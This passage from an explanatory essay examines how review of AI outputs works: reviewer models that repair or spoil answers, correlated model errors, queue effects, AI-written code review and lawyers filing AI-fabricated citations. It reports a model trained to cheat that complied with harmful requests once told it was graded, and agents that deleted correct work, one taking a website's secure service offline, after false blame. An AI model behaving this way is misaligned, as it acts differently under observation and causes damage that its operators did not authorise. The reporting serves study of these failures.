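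The two routes can also combine. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. Outside graded tasks, this model refused harmful requests as reliably as the ordinary one. The researchers could get it to comply by adding a statement that it would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment. Because of its training, the model responded to a statement about grading in a way that another model might not.

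### Testing a single sentence

None of these experiments measured how accuracy changes when the only difference between prompts is the sentence "your answer will be reviewed". Shehata and Li's version with one auditor came closest, but it named a particular AI model, placed a wrong answer in every prompt and used tasks that were mostly too easy to show an improvement.

A better test would use questions with known answers that the model gets right about 70% of the time, so that accuracy could move either way. The prompts would be identical except for one sentence:

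- a neutral statement of similar length, such as "your answer will be stored"
- "a reviewer will correct any mistakes before anyone uses your answer"
- "a reviewer will report any mistakes to your supervisor"
- "nobody will check your answer before it takes effect"

Comparing the two sentences about reviewers would show whether a model responds to the consequences of a caught error, as the incentive formula predicts people do. The researchers should test several wordings of each sentence, since Arslan's results depended on emphasis. They should mark the first answers against a key before any review, and count misses and false alarms separately. They should also record how much the model reasoned and how many of the supplied documents it opened, which would help show whether it did less work or shifted its threshold.

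Detecting a drop from 70% to 68% would take about 8,400 answers for each sentence, or fewer if every version used the same questions. That is a small fraction of the requests Arslan made.

A model might still treat the sentence as a test of its behaviour. To address this, the researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method and train two copies of the model on documents about the same workflow, with a reviewer included in only one copy's documents. Repeating the experiment at several points in training would help show where the habit came from. If the presence of a reviewer already lowered accuracy before reinforcement learning began, the model probably learned the habit from human writing. If the effect appeared only later, the rewards would be the more likely cause.

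## What a reviewing model does to the first model's answers

A reviewing model can change the first model's answer, regardless of how the first model responds to the prospect of review. In the usual loop, the first model answers a question and the reviewer accepts the answer or objects to it. The first model revises its answer if the reviewer objects, and the system then releases the result. In some systems, the reviewer writes the new version itself.

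Review can repair or miss a wrong answer, and it can keep or spoil a correct one. A wrong answer counts as missed if it is still wrong when released, even if the reviewer objected, because a revision can replace one mistake with another.

### One hundred maths problems

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, counted these outcomes for 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of them. Tanveer then gave all 100 solutions to each of three reviewers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer objected, the first model revised its solution once.

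| | No review | Same model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | – | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Wrong answers repaired | – | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 52) | – | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answers spoiled | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct at the end | 52 | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| Tokens per problem | 668 | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

With gpt-oss-20b as reviewer, the first model repaired 12 of the 27 wrong answers that drew an objection, replaced 12 with different wrong answers and left 3 unchanged. It also kept the one correct answer that gpt-oss-20b rejected. After review, 36 answers were still wrong and all 52 correct answers had been kept, so accuracy rose from 52% to 64%.

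Self-review caught more errors but led to fewer repairs, and its gain of 6 points could be chance (p = 0.146). It also rejected 35% of the model's own correct answers, compared with 2% for gpt-oss-20b. This did little harm because the first model returned the same answer after 15 of these 18 mistaken objections. It changed the other three answers, all to wrong ones. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, it would have finished with 43 correct answers, fewer than with no review. A low count of spoiled answers can therefore result from the first model keeping its answers despite objections, rather than from good reviewing.

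The weakest reviewer changed no final answers and doubled the number of tokens used. In one case, its review used fluent mathematical language to praise a solution as correct, although the solution gave 6 and the right answer was 133.

This was a small test with one first model. The difference between the final scores of 58 and 64 could be due to chance (p = 0.238), so the answers each reviewer rejected are stronger evidence. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, and 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews ended early and counted as acceptances. It might have caught more errors if it had seen full solutions and finished every review.

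### How many repairs pay for a spoiled answer

A first model that is wrong almost half the time gives its reviewer plenty to repair. A better model leaves fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to spoil. In the earlier formula for the final error rate, review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that

*c*/*s* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If the first model is right 90% of the time, the review loop raises accuracy only if it repairs wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils correct ones. Tanveer's self-review repaired 19% of wrong answers and spoiled 6% of correct ones, a ratio of about 3. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any first model that was right more than about 76% of the time.

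Tang and Lin (2026) derived this rule for yes-or-no questions in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* and tested models on 1,989 such questions from medicine, science and law. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant, a specialist in the field, disagreed, but gave no reason. All five models in the main test lost accuracy, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. The models changed wrong answers more readily than correct ones, but not by a large enough factor to offset the correct answers they lost. Among four newer models in a smaller test, only Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded the break-even ratio.

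The specialist disagreed with the first answer regardless of whether it was right, so the objection didn't indicate which answers to change. A real reviewer that objects mainly to wrong answers should do less damage.

Revision can raise overall accuracy while making many correct answers wrong. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B revised its own solutions to school maths problems, correcting 381 wrong answers and making 44 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points, but those 44 were 19% of the originally correct answers. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 answers but made 159 correct ones wrong, so its accuracy fell.

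### Agents that undo correct work

When a model is an agent with access to files and services, giving way to a mistaken objection can do lasting damage. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 models on 365 tasks that began with the agent's correct work already in place. A message or document then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agent could find records supporting the work but not the facts that would settle the dispute, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

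In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate existed and that the site needed the setting for secure connections. It deleted the setting anyway, which took the site's secure service offline.

Agents damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest rate, and 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, the highest. Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. Stronger models damaged work less often, but when they did, they had often already cited the evidence that supported it, as in about 59% of Claude Opus 5's damaging runs. Agents were 7 percentage points less likely to defend work they had just built and verified than work they had inherited with saved records.

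Two remedies reduced damaging runs in tests on two of the models. Instructing the agent to demand new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut the rate from 41.9% to 13.2%. Blocking irreversible actions whenever the agent seemed to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence cut it to 10.8%.

Every accusation in the test was false, however, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have had a perfect score. Mao and colleagues didn't measure how often the remedies would also stop an agent from fixing a real fault. The accusations came from simulated colleagues and workspace files, not from a reviewing model that had examined the work, so the test shows how an agent may respond to a confident objection but not how often a reviewer would make a false one.

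### Checking an answer or replacing it

The rise from 52% to 64% in Tanveer's test has two possible explanations. The reviewer may have found flaws that let the first model do better, or it may have known more of the answers and passed them on in its criticism. In the second case, the operator could have skipped the first model and asked the reviewer directly.

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) separates these explanations by also comparing the pair with the stronger model working alone. A strong reviewer can improve on a weak first model just by substituting its own answers, but it can beat its own solo score only if the combination adds something. When Alibaba's Qwen3-8B reviewed and rewrote Llama-3.1-8B's maths answers, accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B alone would have scored 6.4 points higher still.

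One study tested 48 pairs of open models on maths, general knowledge, code and reasoning, with each model in a pair taking a turn as the reviewer. Review gave more accurate results than the stronger model alone in only 9 of the 96 arrangements. In eight of those nine, the reviewer was the weaker model, though usually nearly as accurate as the first. The successful reviewers differed from the others mainly in that they rarely changed the first model's correct answers to wrong ones.

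Reviewers seem to do worse because they read the first answer. One question asked how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Working alone, Qwen3-8B got 11, but as the reviewer it copied the incomplete list and also answered 10. On questions that the reviewer could solve alone but the first model could not, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one.

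Telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer first did not help, because the other model's answer was already in the prompt. Blinded review needs a separate request that leaves that answer out. Zhang and Shrestha therefore had both models answer independently and used a small statistical program to choose between the answers, based on features such as their length and the probabilities the models assigned to their own words.

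| Arrangement | Accuracy compared with the stronger model alone | Cost compared with the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews weaker | −3.0 points | 2.8 times |
| Weaker model reviews stronger | −1.6 points | 2.6 times |
| Program chooses between independent answers | +1.2 points | 1.9 times |

The program had to learn from questions with known answers. A simpler rule, which didn't need such questions, chose the answer that had the higher average probability under the model that produced it. This rule did 3.7 points worse than the stronger model alone.

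These results weaken the case for saving money by having a cheap model draft and an expensive one review, at least on questions with short, definite answers. They may not carry over to the leading models, since the largest model tested had 72 billion parameters and nearly all the experiments ran with extended reasoning switched off. The test can also undercount real checking, because if a reviewer finds a flaw by careful reading but could also have solved the problem alone, the gain counts as substitution.

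### The same model or a different one

Operators often choose a reviewer from another company, hoping it will notice different mistakes. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. A Claude review in a fresh session and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews in fresh sessions found 64.

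GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer, which could explain that result without any benefit from diversity. Song also tried two GPT-5.4 reviews, which found 76 of 145 errors on the 29 pieces with complete data. The mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model from another company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair. Song's program matched findings to errors partly through Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result also depends on which runs are compared.

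Different models raise false alarms of their own. Song attributed about 9% of the other models' false alarms to their training. Most of these were claims that real tools or features did not exist. A reviewer with older training data could therefore wrongly change an accurate sentence about a newer product.

Models reviewing themselves can also be far too lenient. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had written it itself, even though the prompt didn't include its source. Tanveer's self-reviewer rejected too much, so a manager can't correct for self-review by assuming it is always too lenient or always too strict.

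Hiding a model's wrong answer from it did little to help it correct itself. When Jin and colleagues hid the answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. Five rounds of review and revision corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

Asking a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail with both answers hidden. In a pooled test, this caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and overturned 12% of the correct ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) similarly found that smaller models could check proofs nearly as well as leading ones when given several prompts, each for one specific kind of check.

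### Mistakes that models share

In Song's test, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors and Claude found 56. If the two models had missed errors independently, together they would have found about 96, or 32 more than GPT-5.4 alone. They actually found 85, a gain of 21, so their tendency to miss the same errors removed about a third of the expected gain.

The loss can be much larger when models answer questions than when they look for planted errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. Some of this correlation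 is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the correlation between human forecasters is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models tend to share more mistakes, even when they come from different companies. On one test set, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. As a result, models acting as judges overrated weaker models, whose mistakes they often shared. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong whenever they got the question wrong themselves, and in a review loop this second error spoils good answers.

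Stronger models' mistakes are also harder to spot. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weaker models often contradict themselves when they are wrong, while stronger ones build an otherwise consistent argument on an early mistake. Review is therefore harder to justify when the first model is better, because there are fewer errors to fix and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

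### What the reviewer has just done, and what it has heard

A reviewer's threshold for raising an objection can depend on its earlier work in the same conversation. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked three models to check step-by-step maths solutions. Before some of the checks, the model had already checked another problem in the same conversation and been asked to repair it. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this history lowered the false alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points for every model and all five wordings of the instructions.

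The models had become more lenient, with no detectable improvement in sensitivity. For Mistral's Ministral 3, an earlier repair cut the share of correct solutions it rejected from 69.1% in a fresh conversation to 62.6%, and the share of wrong solutions it caught from 96.9% to 95.7%. If correct and wrong solutions are equally common, that prevents about five false alarms for each additional missed error. The change is then worthwhile unless a missed error does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm.

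The researchers had chosen models whose strictness responded to changes in the prompt. One of two models they had screened out became slightly stricter after the earlier repair. Still, an operator who lets a reviewer work through a long queue in one conversation may unknowingly change the reviewer's standards. Starting a new conversation for each case avoids this.

The prompt's description of the first model can matter far more. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. According to the prompt, looking up a figure took 3 minutes and releasing an error lost 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27/600 minutes).

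The reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. When the prompt gave a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in about three quarters of briefs. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of briefs, and at 10% or more it always checked every figure. It almost never checked just a few figures, although even one lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups for 29 of 40 briefs, and 9 of the 40 (22.5%) still had a wrong figure after review. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no briefs had a wrong figure after review. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so all the failures came from lines it had not looked up. Adding a warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified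 but still made no lookups.

The reviewer relied too much on the first model's answers, even though it couldn't get tired or bored. Its prompt understated the first model's error rate, and the reviewer acted as the prompt implied it should. The experiment tested only one reviewing model, but any operator who writes an optimistic error rate into a prompt could cause the same problem.

Review can also waste money when the first model's drafts have no errors. When Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5 write briefs without planted errors, it made no mistakes in 140 of them. Sonnet reviewed 20 of these briefs, checked every figure and corrected nothing. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. About 67 error-free drafts in a row would show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 4.5% and that review wasn't worth its cost at these prices.

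### Choosing a reviewer with few known answers

Two models with the same test score can have opposite effects when they review another model's answers, so test scores alone may not be enough for choosing a reviewer. In *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly. Both then reviewed the answers of Claude Haiku 5.5, which had 786 right. Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 wrong answers but made 122 correct ones wrong, leaving 762 correct. GPT-5.4 mini corrected 93 and made 66 wrong, leaving 813 correct.

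A better method is to try each candidate on a batch of past cases, with "no review" as an option. Establishing the right answers is often the expensive part, but the operator needs them only for cases where the options would release different answers. If one reviewer is 6 correct answers ahead of another and they disagree on only 5 of the unchecked cases, the second can't catch up and the operator can stop checking.

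On batches of 700 questions, Bui and Mai needed about 223 known answers to guarantee a choice within one percentage point of the best option, compared with 599 when they checked questions in random order. Most of the reduction came from skipping questions on which every option agreed. On 1,000 new questions, the options chosen this way were 2.9 points more accurate than those chosen by solo test scores. For two of the four first models, the option selected was no review. In a second test, on numerical reports, the method did no better than choosing by solo scores.

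This method finds the best option available, which may still be bad. Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing figures for 48 reports on Singapore's electricity demand: keeping the figure a model had quoted, or copying the latest result from its calculations. The two sets of figures differed in five reports, and both were wrong in all five, so checking those five was enough to prove an exact tie. When Bui and Mai recalculated all 48 figures, they found that each set had only 8 right. In 35 of the 43 reports where the sets agreed, both had the same wrong number.

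## What happens to first drafts when AI raises their number

AI can change both the number and the quality of drafts that reviewers receive. When a first draft takes minutes, an author can produce more drafts and may check each one less before passing it on. If reviewers' hours stay the same, they have less time for each draft and miss more errors.

The table uses invented numbers to separate these effects. Reviewers have 100 hours a month, and *r* hours of reading leaves a share e^(−2*r*) of errors undetected.

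| | Before AI | More drafts, same care | More drafts, less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts per month | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| First-stage error rate | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Review time per draft | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Share of errors caught | 86% | 49% | 49% |
| Errors left after review | 1 | 15 | 31 |
| Final error rate | 1.4% | 5.1% | 10.3% |

In the middle column, authors are as careful as before, but the final error rate nearly quadruples. A rise in final errors therefore doesn't show that authors have become careless.

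### Why authors may check less

Authors can have good reason to check less even if they know exactly how reliable the AI is. Qi and Wang explain why with a model in which a worker with limited time wants as many successful projects as possible.

Suppose that setting up a project takes an hour and that *t* hours of further work leaves a share e^(−*t*) of failures uncorrected. Without AI, the worker gets the most successes per hour by spending another 69 minutes on each project, and 68% succeed. With an AI that gets 30% of projects right by itself, the best time drops to 36 minutes, and 62% succeed. The worker now produces 21% more successes in the same time, but 63% more failures.

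In this example, the failure rate rises as the AI improves, until the AI alone gets half the projects right and the worker stops checking. After that, further improvements lower the failure rate. The worker loses nothing from a failure except the success itself. In layered review, a bad draft also takes up a reviewer's time, which its author has little reason to consider unless caught errors hurt the author too.

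### When the queue decides what gets a check

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model how a long queue changes a reviewer's standards. The reviewer glances at an AI's draft and estimates the probability *π* that it contains an error. An error that escapes costs *K*. An hour of checking costs *θ*, because other drafts have to wait, so *θ* is higher when the queue is long. The reviewer's skill is *κ*, and after *r* hours of checking the probability that an error remains is *π*e^(−*κr*). The reviewer chooses *r* to minimise

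*θr* + *Kπ*e^(−*κr*).

At first, checking reduces the expected loss by *κKπ* per hour. It is worth starting only if this exceeds *θ*, so the reviewer checks a draft only if its risk is above the threshold

*π*\* = *θ*/(*κK*).

In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, *κ* and *K* are both 2. When the queue is short, *θ* is 0.426 and the threshold is 10.6%. The reviewer checks a draft with a 20% risk for about 19 minutes, which brings its risk down to the threshold. When the queue is long, *θ* is 1.316 and the threshold is 32.9%, so the reviewer approves the same draft without checking it. The reviewer still checks a draft with a 50% risk, but for 13 minutes instead of 46.

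The same number of drafts arrives in both cases, but more of them are risky in the second, so the queue is longer and the average wait rises from 0.75 to 1.76 hours. Bartolucci and Vivo's settings imply that the first-stage error rate rises from about 40% to 69% and the final error rate from about 9% to 32%. The average time spent checking a draft falls from 32 to 21 minutes, so a careless first stage can also make the reviewer less thorough. More drafts would usually have a similar effect, because they also lengthen the queue.

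The reviewer in this model skips drafts because checking them would delay the others too much, not out of laziness or excessive trust. Telling the reviewer to try harder would only make the queue longer.

AI can also lengthen the queue even when it reduces the average time people spend on a task. In another of their examples, people take an hour to do a task by hand. Checking an AI's draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts come back later for repairs that average 2 hours and 20 minutes. The average human time per task falls from 60 to 51 minutes, but if a new task arrives every two hours on average, the average wait rises from 33 to 42 minutes because a few long repairs delay every task behind them. AI shortens the wait only if more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, a rate that would keep a team working by hand busy at least three quarters of the time.

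These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out some ways people might respond. For example, authors in the model don't learn which drafts get through. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that attackers could aim just below a predictable threshold, and suggest adding some random checks. Ordinary authors might also learn to make drafts look safe.

### What happens to AI-written code

Software teams provide some real data. A programmer usually proposes a change in a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. AI coding agents now write entire pull requests.

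*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The projects merged AI agents' pull requests several times faster than people's and discussed them less, even per line of code. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests and 21.5% of people's, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked for it.

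The share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more projects now require someone to look at agents' code but each reviewer looks less closely.

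Agents' pull requests get less independent review than people's if the developer who asked for the change counts as an author, and more if that developer counts as a reviewer. But a developer who helped plan the change may share the agent's misunderstandings.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, but the difference was negligible by its measure of effect size. Pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than people's did, perhaps because they had more faults to discuss or because reviewers read them more carefully. Faster merging could mean that reviewers are approving changes with little scrutiny, as in the queue model, or that the changes are narrower and easier to check. Agarwal and colleagues note that studies disagree about whether agents' changes are larger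 or smaller than people's.

The evidence about defects after merging is also hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 22.7% of the problems agents introduced were still in the latest version of the code. Static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it, identified these problems, and many such warnings are harmless. The figure measures the share of problems that remained, not how often agents introduced them.

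The same paper cites a study by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers later changed agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those changes were corrections. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents' code needed more corrections. For example, if developers changed 40 of every 100 human-written files and 30% of those changes were corrections, they made 12 corrections. If they changed 25 of every 100 agent-written files and 48% of those changes were corrections, they also made 12. Developers might also leave agents' code alone because it works or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

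None of these figures measures how carefully developers checked an agent's work before opening the pull request.

### A conference with twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665, or about 17 for each of the 99 members of the committee that selects papers. A committee of that size would have had about 8 per member in the earlier years.

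The committee is concerned that AI lets people write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or the field. STOC therefore now limits each author to five submissions and makes papers public, with the authors' names. Its call for papers also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which the authors explain their work, which only the committee and reviewers can watch.

These rules shift some of the burden of care back to the first stage. A weak paper now uses up one of its author's five places and appears in public under the author's name, so an error can be embarrassing whether or not a reviewer catches it. Each paper also needs a video, which takes time to make and is hard to make well without understanding the work. The video tests understanding better than it tests correctness, though. Authors can explain an argument fluently and still miss a mistake in it, or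 submit a correct AI-written proof that they can't explain.

The larger number of submissions doesn't by itself show that authors took less care. AI may have helped them finish more good papers, and the committee says that AI makes it easier to solve important open problems. The rules may also have prevented a larger increase, but a limit of five would have done little to restrain the growth if most of it came from people submitting one or two papers each. An independent check of samples from the 2026 and 2027 submissions would be better evidence.

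Other organisations have introduced similar rules. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, limits authors to 12 submissions in 2027. Maruccia (2026) reports that the research archive arXiv will ban authors for a year if their papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as a leftover chatbot comment ("here is a summary"). This penalty gives authors a strong reason to remove obvious traces of AI, but less reason to look for a subtle error in a proof.

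Organisers can also make it easier for authors to be careful. Before the 2026 deadline, STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback* offered authors comments from a tool based on Google's Gemini, partly to help them find technical mistakes.

### More reviewers who do less work

More papers require more reviewers. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) predicts that AI will attract more reviewers, but that most of the new ones won't evaluate the papers. In its theoretical model, people invited to review can decline, read the paper properly or submit an AI-written report. A proper report earns the reviewer credit worth 0.25, and an AI-written one earns a share of that credit that depends on how convincing it looks. Accepting the invitation lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.08, so submitting an AI report becomes worthwhile once it earns 32% of the full credit (0.08/0.25).

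Below that point, only the most conscientious 12.5% of potential reviewers accept, and they all read the papers. Just above it, everyone accepts, but only the same 12.5% read them. If an editor can't tell the two groups apart and sends a paper to two reviewers, there is only a 23% chance that at least one of them reads it. As AI reports become even more convincing, the conscientious reviewers start to give up reading too.

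In the model, authors then spend less effort polishing their papers, because reviewers who don't read them don't reward polish. Polish affects only presentation in the model, so this doesn't mean papers will contain more errors, but authors might stop double-checking their proofs for the same reason. Hakobyan recommends that journals try to detect AI-written reports, and that they accept a larger share of papers to compensate authors for the renewed pressure to polish.

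Two of the model's assumptions look weak for current AI. The first is that an AI-written report is pure noise. In Song's tests, however, AI reviewers caught many planted errors, so an AI report could be more informative than a hasty human one, though if many reviewers used the same AI model, they would tend to miss the same errors. The second is that authors use AI mainly for polish, whereas the STOC committee expects them to use it to solve problems.

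### An AI that comments on draft reviews

AI can also prompt human reviewers to do more work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The human reviewers were the first stage, and an AI checked their draft reviews.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for comments from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system could point out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers saw the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

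Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because the first figure excludes reviews the AI judged good enough to need no comment, but the difference is too large for this exclusion to explain.

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the AI's suggestions, while reviewers across the whole trial adopted 17.7%. The system also rarely commented on misunderstandings of a paper, because it had to be certain and quote the relevant passage to do so. The trial therefore provides evidence that AI comments made some reviews more specific, but weaker evidence that they made them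 more accurate.

In the ICLR trial, reviewers selected to receive comments later wrote replies to authors that were 5.5% longer. By contrast, Hakobyan cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which reviewers who used AI to write their reviews engaged less with authors. Those reviewers may already have been less committed, whereas the ICLR trial chose reviews at random.

The comments arrived after the first draft, so the revision rate measures how willing people were to revise a review, not how carefully they wrote it. Someone who received comments on one review might write the next one more carefully, or might leave vague parts for the AI to flag. Researchers could look for either response by comparing first drafts by people who had already received comments on an earlier review with first drafts by people who had received none.

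## Failures in practice and who answers for them

People rarely have to say whether they left a mistake for someone else to catch. In April 2025, three lawyers in Los Angeles had to explain under oath what they had assumed about each other's work, after their two firms submitted a brief citing nonexistent court decisions.

### A brief that passed between two law firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Jacquelyn Lacey was suing her insurer and wanted to see internal documents that the company claimed were legally protected. The court appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as special master to handle the dispute. His order, which the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) filed with the lawyers' sworn statements, shows how her side produced its ten-page brief.

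A senior lawyer at Ellis George, one of Lacey's two firms, was about to start another trial. He gathered material with Google's Gemini and two AI tools for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw's. He then emailed an outline to the other firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning that he had used AI. An associate there wrote the brief and a partner commented on it. Ellis George finalised it and filed it on 14 April.

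About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The outline's error rate was probably much higher than one in three. The senior lawyer says K&L Gates added "the vast majority" of the cases, and the associate says he verified the ones he found. If K&L Gates supplied even half of the citations and all the errors came from the outline, about two thirds of the outline's citations were wrong.

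| Lawyer | Part in the brief | What he says he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyer, Ellis George | Wrote the outline using AI | His notes were accurate, and someone had checked the citations before filing |
| Associate, K&L Gates | Wrote the brief | The outline's citations were accurate and already checked |
| Partner, K&L Gates | Gave general comments | The outline was accurate, and finalising the brief would include a citation check |

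The senior lawyer relied on a later check, and the associate relied on an earlier one. If their accounts are true, the safety-net effect and over-reliance occurred in the same chain. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards, but he didn't know that AI had done some of the research.

Wilner discovered the problem by looking up the cases. He had found the brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, and says he came close to including the false material in a judicial order. That afternoon he emailed the lawyers about two citations he couldn't confirm. About two hours later they sent a new version that addressed those two but still contained about six AI errors. The K&L Gates partner says he was confident the problem was mostly limited to what Wilner had found. He treated a reviewer's partial list of errors as a complete one. Wilner thought resubmitting the brief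 in this state was perhaps the worst part of the affair.

Wilner then ordered a review of every citation. All three lawyers swore they had personally done one, but their lists of errors are almost identical. For example, all three lawyers say a citation should point to page 477 of a decision, although Wilner had already found the relevant sentence on page 483. The senior lawyer says he compared his findings with his colleagues', so the three reviews were not independent.

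Wilner threw out every version of the brief and refused the requests for documents. He also ordered the two firms to pay State Farm $31,100. Of this, $26,100 reimbursed State Farm for the fees it had advanced for Wilner's work on the problem, and $5,000 went towards its legal costs of nearly $25,000. He called the affair a "collective debacle" but penalised no individual lawyer. Lacey, who had done nothing wrong, did not have to pay but lost the motion.

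Each firm is liable for the full amount, so both have a reason to check work that passes between them. The companies behind the AI tools faced no penalty. The senior lawyer could not say whether a tool had invented the material or he had made mistakes while copying it.

### Court orders that skipped their review

Two federal judges withdrew AI-assisted rulings in July 2025. After questions from Senator Charles Grassley, Wingate (2025) in Mississippi and Neals (2025) in New Jersey wrote to the head of the federal courts' administrative office to explain what had happened.

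The Mississippi order, dated 20 July, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Drafts in these chambers normally go through several rounds of review, including a citation check, but an early draft of this order went onto the public record before any of this review. The defendants pointed out errors, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it.

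The New Jersey opinion, dated 30 June, was also an early draft issued without its intended review. A law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both the chambers and the school. According to Grassley, the defendants' lawyers complained on 22 July, more than three weeks after the opinion appeared, that it attributed to their clients two statements that nobody had accused them of making. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that the judge issued a corrected opinion in late August, which again let the lawsuit continue.

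In both courts, the people who could have caught the errors were the other staff and the judge. The opposing lawyers caught them instead. No reviewer was careless with these drafts, because no review took place.

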